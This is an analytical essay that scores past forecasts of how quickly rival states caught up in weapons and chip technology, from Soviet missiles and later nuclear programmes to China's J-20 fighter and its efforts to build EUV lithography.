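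### Numbers and dates

Wohlstetter scored forecasts of how many weapons the Soviet Union would have, whereas a catch-up forecast gives a date. His evidence can be roughly converted into dates. The October 1964 NIE forecast that the Soviet Union would have at most 700 launchers by mid-1970. The Soviet Union had 720 by October 1967, so even the top of the forecast range was more than two and a half years too late. McNamara's judgement was worse, because he gave no date for something that happened within about five years.

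These errors differ from the one over the atomic bomb. In 1965 officials doubted that Soviet leaders wanted 1,000 ICBMs, but nobody doubted that Soviet factories could make them. Their mistake is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a rival can solve a hard technical problem.

Halperin and Stone proposed a pattern that takes account of this. They thought Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a new weapon, then too quick to assume that it could mass-produce it, and then surprised by how long production went on. The pattern fits the ICBM well, except that early forecasts of when the first ones would be ready for use were fairly accurate. It does not fit the missiles aimed at Europe, which the agencies underestimated from the start.

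### Soviet missiles in the 1970s

Halperin and Stone's other main argument was that the number of missiles alone does not measure a threat. A missile is more dangerous if it is more accurate or carries several warheads that can hit separate targets, and they said officials had expected both improvements too soon. They cited a 1970 statement by the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that the Soviets could have such warheads by mid-1971. The Soviets began deploying them in 1974. But Laird's date assumed the greatest possible Soviet effort, so it was the earliest possible date rather than a best guess. A 1989 CIA review, also in Garthoff's collection, found that the agencies had predicted the arrival of these missiles well.

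Halperin and Stone had a better case on missile accuracy than they could prove at the time. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared the American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. Accuracy is usually measured by the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land.

| | US estimate | Soviet records |
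|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the multiple-warhead missiles first deployed in 1974–75 | 470 metres, later 400 | 650–700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions deployed from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Blast pressure that the strongest silos could survive | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 |
| ICBM warheads by the early or mid-1980s | 7,000–14,000 (forecast in 1974) | 6,200–6,500 (planned) |

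The agencies' first estimate of Soviet missile accuracy was already too high. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B argued that it was too low, and the agencies then raised it further.

The accuracy of Soviet missiles mattered because Americans feared that a first strike could destroy almost all of their land-based missiles. In 1981 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of American silos by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that it barely reached that level in 1991, so in this case the agencies' estimate was about ten years too early.

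Wohlstetter's count ended in 1972 and left out accuracy, so Podvig's findings do not overturn it, but they show that Wohlstetter's result cannot be assumed to hold for later years or for other features of a weapon. The agencies had not always overestimated accuracy, however. Wohlstetter noted that in the late 1950s they underestimated the accuracy of the first Soviet ICBMs.

The 1989 CIA review compared forecast and actual dates for 17 Soviet weapons that the agencies had expected to enter service after 1970. The forecast dates were too early for ten weapons, about right for six and too late for one. In every NIE from 1974 to 1986, the agencies also exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would replace old weapons. In 1975 they expected it to replace over 90 percent of its long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 percent.

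The reviewers traced part of this error to the build-up that Wohlstetter had written about. Analysts had failed to foresee how fast the Soviet Union would deploy missiles in the late 1960s. They then based their later forecasts on that pace, which the Soviet Union never came close to again.

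## The view that followers usually arrive late: later nuclear programmes

The Soviet Union tested its atomic bomb before every date that American and British officials had given. With most other countries, outsiders made the opposite mistake, predicting bombs that came years late or not at all. They first did this during the Second World War, when they feared a German bomb.

### The German bomb

Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb, including Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, feared Germany was already building one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. Albert Speer, who ran German arms production, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the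 raw materials and workers for other weapons.

Their estimate was reasonable. Three or four years from June 1942 meant mid-1945 to mid-1946, and the Americans, with far greater resources, tested their first device in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May.

The Allies took more than two years to find this out. In late 1944 an American scientific mission following the armies searched a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. By then the American project was well advanced, and it continued.

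The Bulletin article argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the American project, although it accepts that the scientists were right to push for it given what they knew. Even if that is right, the episode provides little evidence about how fast a rival can catch up. The scientists feared that Germany was ahead, so they did not see it as a follower. They were also wrong about what Germany would choose to do, and nobody learned how long a determined German effort would have taken.

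### How many countries would build the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded. There were then four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Israel probably had weapons by the end of the 1960s, though it has never announced them. Even counting India and Israel, there were only seven nuclear powers by 1975.

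Kennedy's warning was conditional, so scoring it as a forecast is a little unfair. Governments did act, opening the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised under the treaty not to acquire them.

But many people who attached no such condition were wrong in the same direction. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found that nuclear weapons had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Until 1964 forecasters worried mainly about industrial countries and thought more of them would inevitably build the bomb. By the 1980s they had stopped worrying about those countries and assumed that developing countries would build it, so they asked only when.

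The agencies' record from 1963 supports Yusuf's comparison. Three months after Kennedy spoke, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) listed eight more countries that could afford nuclear weapons within a decade: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. The agencies estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two bombs a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. But they thought that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try. Since so many countries could pay, the analysts expected political determination to matter more than wealth or skill. According to the university archive's summary of the estimate, they concluded that there would be no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years.

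They were right. Five of the eight countries never built a bomb. In October 1964, just after the first Chinese test, the agencies named India as the only new country likely to develop nuclear weapons in the next decade, according to the archive's page on that CIA estimate. India tested a nuclear device nine and a half years later.

Some well-known outsiders did worse. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. In 1982 he thought that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few in the 1980s or, failing that, the 1990s, but none is known to have done so.

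These forecasts can be wrong about whether a country will try to build a bomb, and about how quickly it will succeed if it tries. Sweden and Canada are good evidence that people exaggerated how many countries would want nuclear weapons, but they don't show how long a country takes to catch up, because neither carried a weapons programme through. Yusuf's finding is therefore less useful for catch-up forecasts than it first appears, and countries that made a serious attempt provide better evidence.

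### Why later programmes took longer

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 projects whose governments had clearly decided to pursue a bomb. He measures the time from that decision to the first successful test or, for countries that did not test, to the first usable weapons.

| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
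| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| From 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Iran's project was still unresolved when he wrote in 2012, and the other six had failed.

Most analysts had expected later programmes to take less time, since the science was public and the equipment was easier to buy. Hymans quotes two veterans of the American nuclear programme who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised country with enough determination could have a bomb in less than three years.

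The average of about 17 years for the three later successes depends heavily on North Korea's project, which Hymans dates from 1980 to 2009, or 29 years. The other two averaged about 11 years. That is still longer than the early projects' average of seven, but two projects are too few to show much. The falling success rate is stronger evidence. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early projects succeeding would have been only about 1 in 160.

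Hymans blames political interference in scientific work. A bomb project needs thousands of skilled people to do difficult work carefully and report problems honestly. He argues that they do this when managers respect their professional judgement, and stop when politicians give them arbitrary orders. Most early projects were in countries whose strong civil services made it harder for leaders to meddle, while most later ones were in countries where leaders could promote loyalists and punish experts as they liked.

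Iraq is the clearest example in *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012). Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme in the mid-1980s. In 1987 he asked the engineer Mahdi Obeidi how long it would take to get the first gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, working. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. After about ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium.

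Other explanations fit less well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made it harder to buy equipment and hide a project, but Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that its inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, while projects had been slowing since the 1970s. Poverty does not explain the failures either, since the countries that succeeded had a lower average income per person when they started ($3,773, against $5,520 for those that failed, in 1990 prices).

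Hymans's theory explains past projects better than it would have predicted them. Stalin and Mao Zedong interfered in almost everything, yet their countries built bombs quickly. Hymans replies that Soviet physicists kept much of their independence inside the police state, and that General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese project, protected his scientists from Mao. China tested its first bomb nine years after deciding to build one, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans calls the Chinese case the exception that proves the rule. But an American analyst in 1960 who knew the theory and nothing about Nie would probably have wrongly added several years to the forecast for China.

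Some projects may also have failed because of military attack rather than slow progress. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, which makes it hard to say how long Syria would have needed to build a weapon. Iraq's project ended with the Gulf War of 1991, though Hymans thinks it had already collapsed from within, and he may well be right.

### Forecasts for Iran, North Korea and Iraq

Officials have often predicted dates that were too early for countries that did try to build nuclear weapons. According to Hymans, most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted that Iran would have nuclear weapons by 2000. When it did not, officials moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Gordin suspected that forecasts of the Soviet bomb had stayed at "five years" away even as time passed, and the Iranian forecasts are a much clearer example of a date that kept moving back.

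Some of the delay may have been Iran's choice. In 2012 most experts thought it wanted either a bomb or the ability to assemble one, and a country that wants only the ability can stop just short of a weapon.

American agencies believed that North Korea had built one or two weapons by the 1990s. They based this on the plutonium it probably had and assumed that making a weapon from plutonium would be fairly easy. North Korea did not test a device until 2006, and the explosion largely failed.

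Outsiders both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Western agencies did not know about its large secret project until the 1991 war, and the discovery shocked them. Many people then concluded that Saddam had been months away from a bomb. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, judged that Iraq could not have made one from its own uranium before 1994, and Hymans thinks even that date is too early. Before the 2003 invasion, fear of missing another secret project helped persuade American officials that Iraq had restarted its work, which it had not. Wohlstetter described the opposite swing, from overestimation to underestimation, after the missile gap.

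### When a nuclear programme starts and ends

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, warn that the start and finish dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers seldom check whether their results hold with different dates. Hymans acknowledges the problem and says that other lists show the same trends. That makes the general slowdown more credible, but the choice of dates matters a great deal when scoring a single forecast.

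In 1963 American intelligence agencies estimated that India could test a nuclear device four to five years after deciding to build one. India set up a project to make "peaceful" nuclear explosives in 1964 but shut it down the same year. Its scientists formally resumed work on a device in 1972 and tested it in May 1974. India didn't decide to build an arsenal until 1989, and could probably deliver a weapon by about 1990.

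| Start | Finish | Time taken | The 1963 forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project, 1964 | Test, 1974 | 10 years | 5 to 6 years too fast |
| Work resumes, 1972 | Test, 1974 | About 2 years | 2 to 3 years too slow |
| First project, 1964 | Deliverable weapon, about 1990 | About 26 years | Not about this event |

Hymans uses the first row, which makes India one of the slower early successes. The second row is arguably a better test of the forecast, because the analysts were asking how long India would need once it was committed. But even that comparison is too favourable to India, which had spent the years since 1964 building the rest of its nuclear industry. The analysts had said that their figures applied only to decisions made in the next year or so, and that later decisions might lead to a bomb sooner.

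North Korea's dates are just as uncertain. Its project took 29 years if the 2009 test counts as its first success, 26 if the failed 2006 test is enough, and under 20 if American agencies were right that it had a weapon in the 1990s.

### India and Argentina

In *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, Bollfrass examined American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s to see how often agencies exaggerate. He used only formal assessments that had gone to senior officials, and judged each against what historians now know. India eventually built an arsenal, while Argentina did not and probably never meant to.

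Clear overestimates were a minority. The agencies usually described a country's current abilities accurately, but did much worse at predicting what its leaders would do with them. Additional secret information did not reliably improve those predictions. The agencies were more likely to overestimate a country they thought was in a nuclear race with a neighbour, as India was with China and later Pakistan.

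Forecasts of how long India would need after deciding to go ahead became steadily shorter. The American estimate fell from four or five years in 1963 to between one and three years in 1964, and to within a year in April 1966. British analysts estimated 12 to 18 months in 1965. Bollfrass considers the British estimate and the 1966 American one too optimistic about Indian technology. In August 1972 the American agencies said that India could test between a few days and a year after deciding to. They also put the chance of a test within the next several years at roughly even, and expected India to call any test peaceful. This was a good forecast, since India tested 21 months later and called the test peaceful.

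Yet nobody warned that India's test was close. In 1969 British analysts had promised six months' notice of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full underground test, but said India could conceal preparations for a simple demonstration. After the test, an American review found that the few reports pointing to Indian intentions had received "scant attention". Analysts had also wrongly assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

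US intelligence agencies then shifted in the opposite direction. In October 1974 they thought India was more likely than not to build nuclear weapons and might already have begun. India was in no hurry, and took about 16 more years to get a weapon it could deliver.

American agencies missed a large secret uranium enrichment plant in Argentina until the Argentine government announced it in November 1983. The CIA later wrote that it had known of the plant since 1981, although Bollfrass finds no mention of it in the agency's earlier assessments. The plant produced no enriched uranium until 1986, and Argentina probably wanted it for naval engines, so the failure was less dangerous than it sounds. In July 1984 the agencies thought Argentina was two or three years from being able to separate plutonium, and did not realise that it had abandoned much of the programme.

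Bollfrass's results usefully correct the idea that agencies always raise false alarms. But they cover only two countries, which he chose because their programmes were ambiguous. Many of the assessments he scores as accurate were also vague, and a vague assessment, such as that India is keeping its options open, will rarely be wrong.

### Forecasting the Chinese bomb

China is the main later case in which a poor rival moved faster than many Americans expected. It was also the case the agencies watched most closely, and at the start of the 1960s their best guess for its first test was 1963. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Nuclear Weapons Program* (1960) noted that *U.S. News and World Report* had predicted an earlier test in its January 1960 coverage, in late 1961 or early 1962.

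That summer the Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China, and the agencies became less certain. They made their April 1962 forecast in the CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) and revised it in the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963). Their unfinished draft of December 1962 appears in Burr's collection *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014).

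| Forecast | Expected first test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at best, probably after 1963, "perhaps by as much as several years" | Range included the test |
| December 1962 (draft) | Possibly 1963, more likely some years later | Probably too slow |
| Air Force dissent, December 1962 | 1963 or 1964 | Right |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at best, late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties | Right |
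| August 1964 | After the end of 1964 | At least 11 weeks too slow |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

The analysts reached their apparently excellent July 1963 forecast by studying plutonium, which was the wrong bomb material. Photographs had revealed a small reactor at Baotou that seemed to be for making plutonium. The analysts thought it could have started in early 1962 at the earliest. They allowed a year for the uranium fuel to produce plutonium, and another nine to 12 months to cool the fuel, extract the plutonium and build a device. This gave a date of early 1964, to which they added up to a year or more for ordinary setbacks. A State Department official noted that most of the agencies' representatives privately expected China to take longer.

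The Chinese device used enriched uranium instead. In the same estimate, the analysts had written that the plant being built at Lanzhou could not make weapons-grade uranium before 1966 and probably would not until 1968 or 1969. Burr reports that it was producing some by late 1963. Their best guess for the material China used was therefore at least four years too late. The analysts had hedged by adding that China might have another reactor they had not found, so a test could come "at any time".

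By August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test site at Lop Nur, with a 325-foot tower surrounded by bunkers. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a Special National Intelligence Estimate, judged that the site could be ready in about two months. But the agencies now believed that the Baotou reactor had not started until late 1963 or early 1964. They expected a plutonium bomb to take at least 18 months from the reactor's start, so they put the earliest date at mid-1965.

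The analysts had one piece of evidence for a test that autumn and one against it. They admitted that it would be odd to finish a test site with no device nearly ready, but supposed that the Chinese, working in a remote desert with few trained people, had started on the site early to avoid a last-minute delay. On balance they expected no test until after the end of the year, though they could not rule out an earlier one. Analysts had made a similar mistake in 1947, when they trusted their estimate of Soviet uranium over the evidence of the calcium deliveries.

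Other officials gave more weight to the test site. In September the Soviet ambassador in Washington said that China could test at almost any time, while CIA analysts still thought a date after 1964 more likely. Allen Whiting, the State Department's China specialist, was confident that China would test soon. On 29 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, announced that a Chinese explosion "might occur in the near future", hoping to reduce its effect on world opinion. Burr finds no panic in East Asia afterwards except in Taiwan.

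The CIA's scientific office withdrew the August judgement one day before the test, in a memo of 15 October, Chamberlain (1964), *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*. The test site was essentially complete, flights to it had resumed, and a new look at Baotou showed that the reactor there had had enough electric power to run since March 1963. The office now thought that China could test at any time and would do so within six to eight months. It still thought that the bomb would probably use plutonium.

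### The Chinese hydrogen bomb and long-range missile

China exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test. The United States had taken more than seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first two-stage hydrogen device, and the Soviet Union more than six.

The agencies had expected China to take longer. In April 1962 they wrote that it would not have a thermonuclear weapon by the end of the decade, an estimate that was at least two and a half years too late. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), published four months after the atomic test, called a deliverable thermonuclear weapon unlikely "for several years". China exploded a thermonuclear bomb in the air two years and four months later. "Several" is vague, so the forecast may have been only slightly wrong or not wrong at all, but a reader would hardly have expected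 a test so soon.

By 1967 officials had some warning. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1966 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), China made its first two attempts to develop thermonuclear weapons in 1966. When China announced its 1967 hydrogen bomb test, American officials said it was "no surprise if true", UPI reported in *China says it fires H-bomb* (1967). Zhan (2007) concludes in *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast* that the agencies were wrong about the material in China's first bomb and underestimated its ability to make a hydrogen bomb, but understood the programme in outline.

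The same agencies predicted too early a date for Chinese missiles that could carry such bombs to the United States. In 1962 they thought China would need ten years or more to field an ICBM of its own design. They later shortened this estimate and predicted one by 1971, but the National Security Archive notes that China progressed far more slowly. It did not fly an ICBM over its full range until 1980.

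## Whether export controls and missing know-how hold a follower back: Chinese fighters and chips

China tested its first atomic bomb only four years after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts. Some people conclude from cases like this that refusing to help a rival delays it only briefly. They argue that a determined government will find another supplier, design around the missing part or pay far too much, as Stalin did when Western governments controlled nearly all the known uranium. Others think this argument is out of date because building a modern fighter or chip factory depends on the experience of thousands of engineers, which a rival cannot steal or quickly buy.

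If the first view is right, when a follower catches up depends mainly on how much its government wants the technology, but if the second is right, even a rich and determined government will take a long time.

### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019) make the fullest case for the second view in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They argue that a country copying a weapon needs the leader's know-how as well as what they call "absorptive capacity", which consists of laboratories, test sites, precise machine tools and trained people.

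Around 1900, the equipment and know-how to make weapons were fairly easy to get. Factories could use the same machine tools for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and engineers could write down most of what they knew. Weapons then became much more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If every part could interfere with every other, 300 parts would give about 45,000 pairs to check, and 300,000 parts would give about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

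They mostly find them by building and testing, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint. Three screws that sit less than an eighth of an inch too high can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Even the leader can lose this kind of knowledge. When the United States tried to remake a nuclear warhead material it had last produced in the 1980s, it had few records and almost all the experts had left, and the work took ten years and more than $90 million.

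Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two followers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and the head of its navy had obstructed research on the turbines it needed. Germany still matched the British ships within three to five years.

China had far more help with its stealth fighter, the J-20. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and bought or licensed technology from Russia and Israel. Yet in 2019, more than 20 years after China began work on the J-20, it was still inferior to the American F-22.

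Those 20 years are not comparable with Germany's three to five, because they count from the start of China's own programme, while Germany's count from the leader's ship. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017, so China's lag was about 12 years. That is still much longer than Germany's, and the J-20 did not fully match the F-22. China also took about as long to develop the J-20 as the United States took to develop the F-22, so going second seems to have saved it little time.

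The evidence that China saved little money is weaker. Gilli and Gilli put the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million against $143 million, imply 16 to 30 percent. Two analysts also merely assumed the J-20's price in the week after its first flight.

### Objections to the comparison

Robert Farley, a professor who studies military technology, objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the two cases are too different to compare, because Dreadnought rearranged technology that several navies already had, while stealth required new research. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern comparison, and China had mastered those more effectively than stealth. He added that many industrialised countries can build ballistic and cruise missiles if they choose to.

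Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and used several inventions that were barely ready. They also argued that the F-22 was partly a rearrangement of existing technology, since it improved on the stealth, engines and electronics of earlier American aircraft. This is a good answer about the two weapons they chose, but it does not deal with missiles. The difficulty of copying fighters is therefore not a reason to add years to the forecast for every Chinese weapon.

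Farley's other objection, that Gilli and Gilli had left out export controls, matters more for forecasting. These controls also keep China from advanced American technology. China developed the J-20 with too little experience and without some of the foreign parts it might have bought, so its slow progress cannot show how much each of these mattered. Relaxing the controls would shorten a leader's lead more if the controls were the main obstacle than if inexperience was.

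The think tank CNAS (2019) questioned more broadly whether the past was a reliable guide. It argued that the Soviet Union had never matched American military technology but that China might, because its technical abilities were growing as fast as its economy.

### The J-20: flight, service and numbers

In 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was defending his decision to stop buying F-22s, which gave him a reason to expect slow progress from China. He gave three forecasts of that progress in four months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn’t Get the Memo* recounts the first two. In April he cited intelligence that Russia would have a usable "fifth-generation" fighter, the F-22's class, in 2016 and China four years later. In June he said China would have none in 2020 and "a few hundred" in 2025. In July he told an audience in Chicago that China would have none by 2020 and only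 "a handful of comparable aircraft" by 2025, against about 1,700 American ones.

The J-20 flew on 11 January 2011, while Gates was visiting China. *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012), a staff study for a US congressional commission, reports that prototype tests were originally projected to begin in 2012.

American officials then made a better forecast. *China's New Project 718/J-20 Fighter* (Collins and Erickson, 2011) cites a press report that US intelligence expected a first usable force of J-20s around 2018. In August 2011 the Pentagon told Congress that it did not expect an "effective operational capability" before 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Chinese state media announced that the aircraft had entered service in early 2017, and in February 2018 the air force said it had commissioned J-20s into combat units, according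 to NDTV (2018). By 2025 China had built more than 300, according to 19FortyFive's *China Built 300 J-20 Stealth Fighters While America Was Arguing*.

| Event | Forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | 2012 | January 2011 | 1 to 2 years too slow |
| Entry into service | 2020 (made April 2009) | 2017 | About 3 years too slow |
| First usable force | Around 2018 (made by January 2011) | Combat units from February 2018 | About right |
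| Number in 2025 | "A few hundred" (June 2009) | More than 300 built | About right |
| Number in 2025 | "A handful" (July 2009) | More than 300 built | Far too low |

Two days before the first flight, Gates admitted that the J-20 might be further ahead than US intelligence had predicted. But he told reporters that he had only forecast a "vast disparity" in deployed numbers in 2020 or 2025, and that he stood by that forecast, according to The Washington Times (2011). This was a much safer claim than the one he had made in Chicago. The American half of the Chicago forecast also failed. By the end of 2025 there were fewer than 1,700 F-22s and F-35s worldwide, including those bought by allies.

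Many people who followed the Chinese armed forces thought the J-20 was part of a pattern of underestimating China. Vice Admiral David Dorsett, the head of US naval intelligence, said in January 2011 that the United States had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how quickly Chinese weapons would be ready. A former Australian intelligence analyst, reviewing 2025 for the Lowy Institute, thought people still generally underestimated China's pace.

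Chang and Dotson found a more mixed record. They examined four Chinese weapons that had been called surprises. American analysts did not foresee a new submarine, and they expected the J-20 and an anti-ship missile to take longer than they did. But officials knew about China's anti-satellite weapon and knew that a test might be coming. Chang and Dotson found "no universal trends", even though choosing weapons already known as surprises should have made forecasts look too slow. They relied on public statements, so secret estimates may have been better or worse.

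### The missing engine

The J-20 joined combat units in 2018 without the engine its designers wanted. The American F-22's engines let it fly faster than sound without burning much extra fuel, and can direct their thrust to help it turn. According to Gilli and Gilli, China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and as of 2018 its engineers had not found the main cause. An earlier Chinese fighter, copied from a Russian aircraft, reportedly had an engine that needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian original.

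China fielded the J-20 with weaker engines instead. Collins and Erickson had described this option in January 2011, when they identified engines as the main bottleneck. They warned that older engines would make the aircraft much easier to detect, and an aviation expert told them that China could make up for short-lived engines by building more of them. Their forecast was better than Gates's because they distinguished between having an aircraft in service and having one as good as the F-22.

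Gates's forecast that China would have no comparable aircraft by 2020 was right if a J-20 without its intended engine does not count as comparable, though 300 inferior stealth fighters would probably still be dangerous to a pilot who met them. National Security Journal's *China’s J-20 Stealth Fighter Explained in 3 Words* reports that the J-20 now has the intended engine, the WS-15, but gives no evidence of how many have it, so it does not show whether China had a handful of comparable aircraft in 2025 or hundreds.

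The engine is therefore evidence for both sides. China worked around the problem well enough to field the aircraft earlier than Gates had forecast, but in 2019 it still lacked an engine like the F-22's after more than a decade of spending and spying.

### Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon, a step called lithography. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer features. Most machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts and makes its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second.

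In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from sending an EUV machine to China. The United States also restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and in 2020 it tightened the rules so that TSMC of Taiwan, the leading contract chipmaker, could no longer make Huawei's chips. That August the head of Huawei's consumer business, Richard Yu, said Huawei's next high-end phone chip might be its last.

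In October 2022 the United States went further and restricted sales of equipment to Chinese factories making processors of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or better. It also restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips, to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. (These generation names no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number means denser circuits.)

Yu's forecast held for three years, until Huawei released a phone in August 2023 with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. SMIC had no EUV machine, so it used older DUV machines from ASML and printed the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. TSMC had also used DUV for its first 7-nanometre chips, which were in phones, including Huawei's, by 2018. SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chip came about five years later.

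The phone is poor evidence that the 2022 controls failed, though many people treated it as proof. The analysis firm TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the new rules, so SMIC already had the machines and the method. The earlier ban on EUV had not stopped China from making 7-nanometre chips, but it had forced SMIC to keep using a method that TSMC was leaving behind.

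The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said in September 2023 that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Huawei went on to sell millions of phones with them, so cost was a better reason for doubt than quantity. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for its 5- and 7-nanometre chips, and that its share of usable chips was less than a third of TSMC's. Huawei could accept this when it had no other supplier, but a company with a choice of suppliers probably would not.

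### Forecasts of a Chinese EUV machine

ASML's chief executives have made the best-known forecasts about Chinese lithography. In 2021 Peter Wennink warned that if export controls shut it out, China would be able to do everything itself in 15 years, or by about 2036. In December 2024 his successor, Christophe Fouquet, said that the ban on EUV machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. In April 2025 he said that China would need many years to build one.

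Fouquet's first statement gives a lag of 10 to 15 years, and the date this implies depends on the starting year. Chipmakers first sold chips made with EUV machines in volume around 2019, and counting from then gives 2029 to 2034. Counting from 2024 gives 2034 to 2039. ASML also has reasons both to understate and to overstate the lag. It sells DUV machines to China, so it gains by warning that controls will create a competitor, but it also gains if investors think its lead is safe.

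In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had finished an EUV prototype in Shenzhen early that year. If so, the machine already existed when Fouquet spoke in April. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

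ASML's history suggests a longer wait. It built its first EUV prototype in 2001, 18 years before EUV chips were on sale in quantity. Adding 18 years to 2025, the date of the Chinese prototype in Shenzhen, gives 2043. If that prototype is closer to the pre-production machine ASML shipped in 2010, the gap is nine years and the forecast is 2034. A follower can save time because it knows which light source worked, much as the Soviet Union knew that plutonium worked. But analysts could identify the American step that matched Soviet progress on the bomb, whereas outsiders do not know enough about the Shenzhen prototype to tell whether it matches ASML's 2001 machine or its 2010 one.

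The hiring of ASML's engineers tests the argument about know-how more directly than hacking did. Gilli and Gilli accept that people can pass on unwritten knowledge face to face, but argue that each person knows only a small part of a modern system. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, for example. A recruited team might therefore get a prototype running but still lack the knowledge to make it reliable.

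The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). His confirmation makes the programme's existence more certain but is little evidence of when it will produce chips. Huawei also benefits if Americans think the controls are failing, as Khrushchev benefited when Americans believed his claims about missiles.

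A Chinese start-up has separately shown an EUV light source with 90 percent domestic parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light source produces 15 watts, whereas ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use its machines for mass production, because a machine with a dim source prints too few chips an hour.

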